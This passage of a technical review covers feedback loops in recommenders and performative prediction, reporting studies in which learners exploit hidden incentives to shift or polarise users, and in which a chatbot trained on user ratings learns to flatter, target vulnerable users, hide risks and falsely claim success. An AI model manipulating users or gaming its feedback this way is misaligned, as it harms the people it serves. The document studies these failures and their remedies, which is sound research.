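Jiang and colleagues cite two studies that looked for these effects in real data. A 2014 analysis of MovieLens found that the range of films recommended to users, and the range they rated, narrowed over time. This does not by itself show that the recommender caused the narrowing, because the baseline may have been drifting, as it may when watch time rises. A 2015 study of Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers.

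Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, explains why better evidence is hard to get. Changing a live recommender can require the work of several engineering teams and may lose revenue. Outsiders rarely have access to the data, and even insiders must judge happiness or quality from proxies such as clicks. To test the whole loop, the platform must also keep each user in the same group for months and train a separate model on each group's data, which the Bing experiment did not require. If one model is trained on both groups' data, each group's recommendations partly reflect the other's behaviour, and the comparison misses much of the feedback.

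*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* combines a theory like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which users' tastes drift towards what they see while the recommender adapts to them, with an experiment on a large video platform that reduced exposure to some content. Such an experiment can show whether a remedy helps, but it cannot on its own show that tastes had drifted, because people who see less of something will usually watch less of it whatever their tastes. To separate changed tastes from the effect of reduced exposure, the platform could afterwards give both groups the same recommendations for a while and check whether their choices still differ.

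## Auto-induced distributional shift and hidden incentives, from 2020

A viewer whose tastes have drifted towards one kind of film is easier to predict. A recommender can therefore become more accurate either by learning what its viewers like or by changing their tastes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm will learn to do the latter.

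Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for changes in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. In news recommendation, ADS can change who visits, for example if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or it can change what the same readers want to read. ADS isn't always harmful. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions is installed to make collisions rarer, even though its predictions then turn out false. The researchers were concerned with shifts that raise the learner's score in a way its designers did not intend.

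### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In their terminology, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues an incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model would do better on a test if it memorised the answers, but researchers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

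Ordinary supervised learning hides the incentive to cause ADS because it is myopic. Each update reduces the error on the current data, regardless of what data the model will face later. A shift can only improve future scores, so these updates do not favour models for causing one. A shift may still happen as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues worried that engineers might depend on this protection without knowing it, and then remove it with a change that looked harmless.

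A learner in a large system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too difficult, which makes it hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden. The paper therefore introduces two problems simple enough that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. These are called unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on their code.

### A prediction test and a game against one's past self

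In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current round is zero. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number loses all its variance in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the first, for a total of 1.25. Gradient descent does not find this solution, because it compares each prediction with the number that has just arrived, and on average this pulls the prediction back to zero.

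The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. The table gives the learner's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues specified that the learner should maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

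Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, although the measure of performance was the same and each learner was still myopic between copying steps.

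In the prediction test, a learner that happens to predict 0.6 for the second number soon has a lower error than the others, so population-based training copies it. A large population contains more such outliers, and a short interval between copying steps gives gradient descent less time to correct them.

Population-based training also encouraged cooperation when the interval was a single round, too short to measure an action's later effect. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and so has a higher reward when the method compares scores. Suppose five learners all cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It scores 0.5 while the others score 0, so the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round the copy scores 0.5, because the previous action in its game was cooperation, but the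 original scores −0.5. A round later both score −0.5, and the method begins replacing them with cooperators. Krueger and colleagues describe a repeating cycle, but according to their reward table the defectors disappear within a few rounds.

The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage when population-based training compares their scores. In both tests, it reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

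### An identification error in Q-learning

Q-learning failed the game even without population-based training. This algorithm estimates each action's value and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, an action's value was its average immediate reward, and the learner chose at random in one round out of ten. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and such failures persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues got this result by starting the learner with one artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and with cooperation as its previous action. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

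Control engineers would recognise the learner's mistake. The reward depends partly on the previous action, which the learner does not observe and which tends to match the current action. This happens, for example, when the learner cooperates 95 per cent of the time in one period and defects 95 per cent of the time in another of equal length.

| Period | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
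|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both pooled | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defection pays 0.5 more in each period, but in the pooled data cooperation appears to pay 0.31 more. This happens because most of the cooperation took place in the period when the previous action was usually cooperative too. The reward can be written as

reward = −0.5 + (1 if cooperated last round) − (0.5 if cooperating now)

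In the pooled data, cooperation preceded 90.5 per cent of the rounds with cooperation and 9.5 per cent of the rounds with defection. This difference raises the apparent value of cooperating by 0.81, from −0.5 to 0.31. The input is correlated with an unrecorded disturbance, as in the furnace with instantaneous responses.

Adding the previous action to the model corrects the sign, since the reward for defecting is exactly 0.5 higher in either row of the reward table. Recording which actions the learner chose at random, and using only those, also works. They are spread evenly over the two periods, so they give averages of −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which is the right difference. The data therefore contain enough excitation, but Q-learning pools the random choices with the deliberate ones. With this pooling, the learner would have to choose at random in about 30 per cent of rounds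 before the averages had the right sign.

In the real runs, the learner's estimates also changed its behaviour. While it mostly cooperated, its occasional defections brought high rewards, which would eventually make it switch to defecting. Repeated defection then brought low rewards, which would make it switch back. This probably explains why both estimates stayed close to −0.07 in the runs that failed. The learner's reward was also about −0.07 per round in those runs, compared with about −0.47 in runs where it correctly learned to defect. Like the self-tuning regulator, it did well with a wrong estimate, but its designers had wanted it to forgo that reward.

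Context swapping prevented the failure in every run. With swapping, the previous action in each game came from another learner, so it was no longer closely tied to the current learner's choice.

### The news simulator

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who like the top article visit more often, and seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it. The simulator produces both kinds of ADS by construction, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would increase them. They ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

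Population-based training made the learners accurate sooner, but it also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training was associated with more shift only above about 60 per cent accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

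That conclusion is less certain than the unit test results. A uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a consequence of the shift. Comparing learners of equal accuracy therefore does not isolate the effect of the incentive. The pattern also depended on the simulator's settings. It held as long as the types of user were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than users' interests.

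Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The 20 copies of the news service began with the same users but diverged, so a learner that moved to another copy had an audience with different interests. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning.

### Learning to polarise users

Even after correcting the Q-learning error, an engineer might still not know whether the learner would pass the test. With a correct model of the game, the learner will defect if it values only the current reward, but cooperate if it values the next one equally. Identification theory can provide the model, but it does not address whether a learner should use the influence the model describes. Control engineers rarely faced this question, because they installed controllers to influence a system. A thermostat is meant to use the effect of fuel on temperature, but people may object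 to a recommender that uses the effect of its early recommendations on their political opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which maximises the total reward over a sequence of actions and so takes future effects into account. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. A platform cannot check this from its log, because the log only covers a world where recommendations do affect preferences. Researchers can check it in a simulation by removing the effect and training again.

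Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated service recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Showing users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. They based this rule on studies of social media that found such a reaction, but greatly simplified it.

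A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It first tested the user's leanings, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although the user clicked on few of them, and spent the second half of the interaction showing articles from the user's own side. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on. With centrist users, whom it could not polarise, it mostly recommended what they already liked.

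A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the time and then recommended only the source with the best results. Kasirzadeh and Evans considered this a further reason for concern, because repeated training still converged to the polarising strategy. The similar rewards also suggest that, in this simulation, a platform would lose little by ruling that strategy out.

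### Estimating and penalising shifts

To rule out unwanted changes in preferences, a platform needs to estimate the changes and decide which are unwanted. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed doing both before deployment. They trained a neural network on records of what users were offered and what they chose, then used it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The training records were themselves simulated, using a mixture of recommenders, which helps for the same reason that switching between controllers helps to identify a furnace's dynamics.

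The records contain choices but not preferences, so the method has to assume how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues found in their tests that one somewhat inaccurate assumption did little harm. They suggest that errors in predicting choices could help reveal a bad assumption, but nobody knows the correct one for real users.

They then compared the outcome with two references, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations (which they called natural preference shifts). For each recommender, they calculated how much value the chosen items would have under the user's actual preferences and under each reference.

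| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by moving users to tastes that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their initial tastes, their eventual choices had no value. The myopic recommender also moved users in this direction, though less far, so hiding the incentive did not prevent the shift.

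The penalised recommender's high scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, because its training objective was the sum of all three. Its engagement was 30 per cent lower than with unpenalised reinforcement learning and 8 per cent lower than with the myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Training on estimated users is a better test of the method. A penalised recommender trained only on the learned user model scored a total of 15.52 with the true simulated users, close to the 16.05 of the one trained directly on those users. The learned model was less reliable for an unpenalised recommender, whose total it estimated at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It therefore understated the problem it was meant to detect, although it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

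The choice of reference also remains a value judgement. A platform that penalised every departure from initial preferences would discourage people from developing new interests. Random recommendations avoid this problem, but in simulations by Jiang and colleagues they also pushed tastes towards extremes.

### Objectives that no experiment can measure

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove the incentive from the objective without deciding which preferences are good. They call part of the environment delicate if designers cannot easily specify what state it should be in and a learner could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs may be an example. Their learner receives the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

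In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route. The agent can push the person into a river, and an ordinary learner does. Under the path-specific objective, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because its reward is then calculated with the path clear. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but designers could not easily write one for every way of influencing someone's beliefs.

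The path-specific objective is named after the paths of arrows along which effects travel in causal diagrams. The agent has an instrumental control incentive if a path leads from its action through the delicate variable to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea with a thought experiment in which the agent can choose its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects. The question is whether that choice would matter to the agent. The path-specific objective cuts the paths from the action into the delicate variable and keeps the rest.

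Randomising the prediction identifies the feedback strength b, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that path-specific effects over more than one step are not identifiable from experiments. Suppose a platform shows someone a political video on Monday. She visits more often as a result, and her opinions change, partly because of what she sees on the extra visits. The objective should count the extra watch time on Friday that comes from her visiting more, but with her opinions as they would have been without the video. An experiment can show what viewers do with or without the video, but nobody can observe a viewer who visits as often as if she had seen it and holds the opinions she would have had otherwise.

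To solve this problem, the designers need either a simulator in which they can combine the two cases or further assumptions about how the cases are related. More data and stronger excitation do not solve it. The designers must also draw the causal diagram, measure beliefs at least partly, and decide what counts as delicate.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a version of Krueger's news simulator. They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as something the service could legitimately earn. The learners still trained on users' actual clicks. The researchers changed only the score that population-based training used to select learners. One version calculated the score with interests fixed at their initial values. The other two used the interests users would have had if recommendations had been random, or if interests had followed a simple assumed trend. Averaged over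 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

None of them stopped the drift, because people in this simulator become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if influence on the delicate part is unlikely to do harm when there is no motive behind it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a part stable and say that stability is hard to prove.

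Their experiment also helps explain why context swapping had failed. Swapping initially slowed learning and therefore drift, but later it made the learners more accurate, which increased drift. The copies of the news service had also become different from one another, and each learner returned to the same copy at regular intervals, so it could still benefit from changes it had made there earlier.

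### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies also train language models on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users gave the model's conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the model on those ratings.

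In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they gave it high ratings for agreeing. In another version, only 2 per cent of users gave such ratings, and background information contained hints about who they were. The model then encouraged those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

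Myopia did not prevent harmful behaviour in this setting, because the harmful answer earned its thumbs-up immediately. Williams and colleagues connect such behaviour with ADS, but in the therapy setting the model exploited differences between users and did not need to change them. Another of their settings, in which users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, is closer to ADS. The model learned to leave out the risks, and in the simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later replies more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

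Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75 per cent of the training data. Another approach used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. When the tool failed in a booking task, the chatbot trained this way no longer falsely claimed success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

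The information a model can observe about users affects which strategy it learns. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained for user satisfaction could not tell different types of user apart. It still distinguished people who were at fault from people who were not, but it became more likely to endorse everyone, including users who explicitly asked for the opposite. The same training process could also produce targeting like that found by Williams and colleagues.

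A public case followed on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

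The release does not show how much of the problem the ratings caused. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that these changes looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. All the changes shipped in the same update, so separating their effects would require versions of the model with different combinations of them.

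Other developers combine user ratings with separate safeguards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a reward model on "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. The reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, because users seldom give a refusal a "Love" reaction. The developers therefore used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different lengths of time, so that designers can reward some and penalise others.

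In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support users' well-being, likewise criticises signals that reward whatever feels supportive in the moment. A longer horizon could penalise answers that please people now and harm them later. But it would also reveal the incentive, hidden by myopia, to raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

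## Performative prediction: what retraining converges to, 2020–2026

Retraining on the latest data hides the incentive to change people's preferences, but the deployed model may change them anyway. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked where repeated retraining leads. One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes these applicants more likely to default, so the bank trains its next model on data partly shaped by the last one.

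### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. For each θ, the distribution map D gives the distribution of the data that people produce while that model is in use. In the running example, θ is the single prediction p, and D(p) is the distribution of watch times around s + b p. D doesn't depend on earlier models, and the people training the model generally don't know D.

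The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on data point z. A change of model affects both the predictions and the data, which is why θ appears twice. Retraining ignores the second effect and finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t))

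A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θx. The actual chance is

1/2 + (m + eθ) x

The coin's own bias is m, and e is the feedback strength. Under squared loss,

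PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2e) θ²

Each retraining replaces θ with m + eθ, so the stable model is θ = m / (1 − e). If e is below 1/2, the performative risk is lowest at θ = m / (1 − 2e). The table uses m = 0.1 and e = 0.25.

| Model θ | Predicted chance of heads when x = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 (stable) | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
| 0.150 | 0.650 | 0.638 | 0.2313 |
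| 0.200 (optimal) | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model is wrong on average, yet it has the lower loss. Squared loss is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the model's average error. The variance is 0.2322 for the stable model and 0.2275 for the optimal model, and the squared errors are 0 and 0.0025. The optimal model's exaggerated forecast moves the coin further from 50:50, which reduces the variance by more than the squared error it adds.

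Retraining would undo the gain. The best fit to the optimal model's data is θ = 0.15, which has a loss of 0.2275 on those data, below the optimal model's 0.23. But once θ = 0.15 is deployed, the coin's bias weakens and the loss rises to 0.2313. Further retraining brings θ back to 0.133.

Someone who minimises performative risk is therefore deliberately using the incentive that worried Krueger and colleagues. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model influences and can't be decided from the loss function alone. The optimal model can also be more cautious than the stable one. With e = −0.25, a more extreme forecast moves the coin's odds closer to 50:50, so the optimal θ is 0.067 and the stable θ is 0.08. In the running example, the optimal and stable models coincide.

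*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. To check stability, the platform deploys the model, fits a new one to the resulting data and sees whether the two agree. To confirm that a model is optimal, the platform would need to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. This is an identification problem that the platform cannot solve with data logged under a single model.

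### Why retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient with respect to the model changes by at most β per unit change in the model or in a data point.
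- The loss is γ-strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least γ.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data collected while θ is deployed. The proof compares two starting models, θ and θ′, a distance d apart.

1. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so the average gradient there is zero.
2. Replacing those data with the data from θ moves the data points by at most εd on average. By smoothness, the average gradient at G(θ′) is now at most βεd.
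3. On the new data the best fit is G(θ). By strong convexity, the gradient at any other model is at least γ times its distance from G(θ), so G(θ′) can be at most (εβ/γ) d away.

This outline assumes that the best fits lie inside the permitted range, but the full proof also covers the edges. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it at a geometric rate from any starting model.

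In the running example, raising p by 1 moves the average watch time by b, so ε is the absolute value of b. Squared loss has β = γ = 2. The theorem therefore requires b to lie between −1 and 1, which matches the earlier calculation.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, the loss yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, is not strongly convex. If every outcome y equals εθ and the current θ is 0.1, outcomes are slightly positive, so the best fit is −1. Outcomes then become negative, and the best fit becomes 1. Retraining alternates between the two extremes however small ε is, because without curvature in the loss, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit across the whole range.

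### The condition as a bound on loop gain

In control theory terms, εβ/γ is a bound on the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop. The small-gain condition is a similar test, which guarantees stability when the gain is below 1. Because it uses few details of what is inside the loop, many stable loops fail it.

For linear feedback there is an exact test. Suppose a platform predicts watch times for two episodes of a series, and people who watch the first often go on to the second. Each minute of predicted watch time for an episode adds 0.5 minutes to its own average. Each minute predicted for the first episode also adds 2 minutes to the second. If the only initial error is one minute in the first episode's prediction, the errors develop like this:

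| Round | Error for first episode | Error for second episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The combined error doubles before it shrinks. It can grow by a factor of up to about 2.1 in one round, so the small-gain condition fails. Retraining still converges because the matrix of feedback strengths has a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) of 0.5. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) states the general result that, with finitely many parameters and linear feedback, retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.

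The theorem also excludes most neural networks, since their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. Squared loss is strongly convex in the predictions, whatever network produced them. The paper's condition is √(Cε) M / γ < 1, where M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction and C limits how much deployment can reduce the frequency of any kind of input. If the set of functions the network can represent is convex, retraining converges to unique predictions. Otherwise it reaches a neighbourhood of a stable model.

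In exchange, they assume a stricter form of sensitivity, based on the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is finite only if the distributions cover the same cases, so deployment may make some kinds of data more or less common but may not introduce new ones. Their example is a social network whose users edit and resubmit rejected posts. The theorem also assumes that every round of training finds the best possible network, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

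### Converging to the worst model

Convergence does not guarantee that the stable model is a good one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this distance can be too large to be useful, by constructing problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

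The same can happen with the coin. Let m = 0 and e = 0.75, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the predictions are valid probabilities. The performative risk is now 0.25 − 0.5θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0. Starting from θ = 0.4, the risk rises from 0.17 to 0.205 and then 0.225, approaching 0.25. Each new model fits the latest data better than the previous model but makes the coin harder to predict. Control researchers had met the same problem in the 1990s, when alternating between identification and redesign moved a thermostat's gain away from its best value.

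In Miller and colleagues' example, this happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining converges throughout that range, but performative risk is concave. Below γ/(2β), performative risk is convex if mixture dominance also holds. This condition requires that any fixed model's expected loss on the data from a model partway between two others be no higher than its expected loss on the corresponding mixture of the data from those two.

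Miller and colleagues show that performative risk can remain convex however strong the feedback is, if the model only shifts or stretches a fixed distribution in proportion to its parameters. The running example belongs to this class, and its performative risk, (s + b p − p)² plus the noise variance, is convex in p for every b.

When the risk is convex, trial and error can find the optimum, but usually slowly. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, then choosing the best model as if the estimate were exact, an approach they link to certainty equivalence in control. In the first coin example, the bias is 0.1 in the data from θ = 0 and 0.15 in the data from θ = 0.2. These values give m = 0.1 and e = 0.25, so the optimal θ is 0.2. The method requires that the deployed models differ enough to reveal the map and that the assumed form of the map is correct.

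### Smaller steps and slower audiences

When retraining overshoots, the platform can move only part of the way to the new fit. With a step size h, the running example becomes

p(t+1) = p(t) + h (s + b p(t) − p(t))

Each round multiplies the prediction's distance from the resting point by 1 − h(1 − b). With s = 5 and b = −1.5, the resting point is 2, and full retraining (h = 1) from 1.9 moves the prediction away from it. Half-steps (h = 0.5) from 1.9 give 2.025, 1.994 and 2.0016. The smaller step leaves the resting point at 2, because the platform does not change a prediction that already matches its outcome.

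For any b below 1, retraining converges if the step size h is smaller than 2 / (1 − b). For b above 1, no step size works, because the factor 1 − h(1 − b) is greater than 1 for every positive h. Smaller steps only slow the divergence. The economists' method of averaging all past outcomes also converges only for b below 1, since averaging amounts to taking ever smaller steps.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a convergence theorem for gradient descent, which takes such partial steps. In this example, the theorem covers half-steps only when b is between about −0.29 and 0.29. The range is this narrow because the theorem relies on sensitivity, which measures the size of a shift but not its direction. An engineer who knows that b is negative could choose a step that corrects the overshoot, and knowing the sign is more useful here than a tighter bound on the size of b.

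An audience that responds slowly has the same effect as a small step. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the framework to populations with memory and generalised results from the 2020 paper to them. In the version that Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe, a share a of the population responds to the new model in each round while the rest of the distribution stays as it was:

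new distribution = (1 − a) × previous distribution + a × D(θ)

In the running example, the platform has just fitted its model to the previous average, so that average is also the current prediction. Retraining therefore gives p(t+1) = (1 − a) p(t) + a (s + b p(t)), which is the formula for a step of size a. If half the audience responds each week and b = −1.5, the platform can retrain fully every week and its prediction will still converge to 2.

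When b is positive, a slow audience response delays convergence. With b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, each round removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance, compared with 50 per cent for an audience that responds at once. A slow response can also cause a short experiment to underestimate the lasting effect of a prediction. Raising the prediction by one minute for a single round would produce a measured effect of 0.05 minutes, although a lasting increase would eventually add 0.5.

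### Hardt's penalty for strong feedback

Positive feedback above 1 needs a different remedy. Hardt adds a penalty to the squared loss, so that the platform minimises

(p − y)² + δ p²

Regularisation of this kind normally keeps a model from fitting noise. Here it reduces the loop gain. The best prediction is now the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, which gives

p(t+1) = (s + b p(t)) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by b / (1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever |b| < 1 + δ. The resting point moves to s / (1 + δ − b).

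| Method, with s = 5 | b = −1.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | oscillates ever further from 2 | grows without limit |
| Half-steps | converge to 2 | grow without limit |
| Penalty with δ = 1 | converges to 1.43 | converges to 10 |

(The entries for full retraining and half-steps assume a start at zero or any other positive value away from the resting point.)

The penalised model settles, but its predictions are biased. At the resting point of 10, the average outcome is 5 + 1.5 × 10 = 20, twice the prediction. Always predicting 0 would be closer, since the average outcome would then be 5. The platform also needs an upper limit on b to choose δ safely. Hardt suggests δ = 2b as one choice that works for any positive b, but this also requires some idea of b.

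Hardt's main claim is about rankings. Suppose each video x has its own baseline s(x), which might reflect its quality, and b is the same for all videos. Each penalised prediction then converges to s(x) multiplied by the same number, so if the baselines do reflect quality, the videos end up ranked by quality. For example, suppose a good video has a baseline of 3 and a poor one has a baseline of 1, with b = 1.5 and δ = 1. If the platform initially predicts 0 for the good video and 10 for the poor one, the good video ranks higher after five rounds, and the predictions approach 6 and 2.

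The result holds even if each deployment changes how often people encounter each video, as long as none disappears from the data. More viewings of a video give it more weight in the total loss, but they don't change the best prediction for it. The 2020 theorem counts such changes towards the sensitivity ε, although they are harmless here if the model is flexible enough to fit every video's average. A model that must compromise between videos will favour the ones that appear most often.

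The assumption that all videos share the same b matters more. Hardt also derives where retraining settles when feedback varies between videos, s(x) / (1 + δ − b(x)), and notes that this need not follow the stable signal. Suppose the good video gains little from a high position and has b = 0.5, while the poor one has an eye-catching thumbnail and b = 1.75. With δ = 1, the good video settles at 2 and the poor one at 4, so retraining converges to the wrong order. Hardt remarks that a platform whose clicks are 90 per cent ranking and 10 per cent quality will eventually settle on quality, but this applies only if ranking affects every item in the same way.

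A platform that knows b can also convert the penalised prediction into the stable point of the original loss, and Hardt shows how to recover b from two rounds of retraining. When b is above 1, that stable point has little practical value. In the example with s = 5 and b = 1.5, it is −10 minutes, and with several videos the conversion would reverse their order.

Instead of using the penalty, the platform can rescale all the predictions after each round to keep their overall size constant. Suppose outcomes are α times a stable signal plus b times the rescaled prediction, with the signal and prediction both scaled to size 1. For any α > 0 and b ≥ 0, the predictions then converge in direction to the signal unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between prediction and signal by at most b / (α + b). With α = 1 and b = 9, an initial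 angle of 90 degrees falls below 14 degrees within 20 rounds. The platform doesn't need to know b, but its scores no longer estimate watch time in minutes, so this method suits platforms that use scores only for ranking.

Hardt extends the analysis in several directions:

- If the baselines and feedback strengths change over time, the penalised predictions still forget their starting point, provided the loop gain stays below some fixed number less than 1. They converge if the changes die out, and follow a repeating path if the changes are periodic.
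- If people click or don't click, the same equation can describe the log-odds of a click. Retraining with the usual logistic loss then follows the linear recursion even though the click probability responds nonlinearly.
- If the platform updates a linear model after every single observation, small enough steps converge whenever b is below 1 + δ, including for large negative b. The steps must shrink over time but add up to infinity, because steps of constant size leave some error from noise.

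The last result also requires the features to vary by a minimum amount in every direction under every deployed model, a condition known in adaptive control as persistent excitation. A recommender that shows everyone nearly the same videos may not meet it.

### Training on model-generated text

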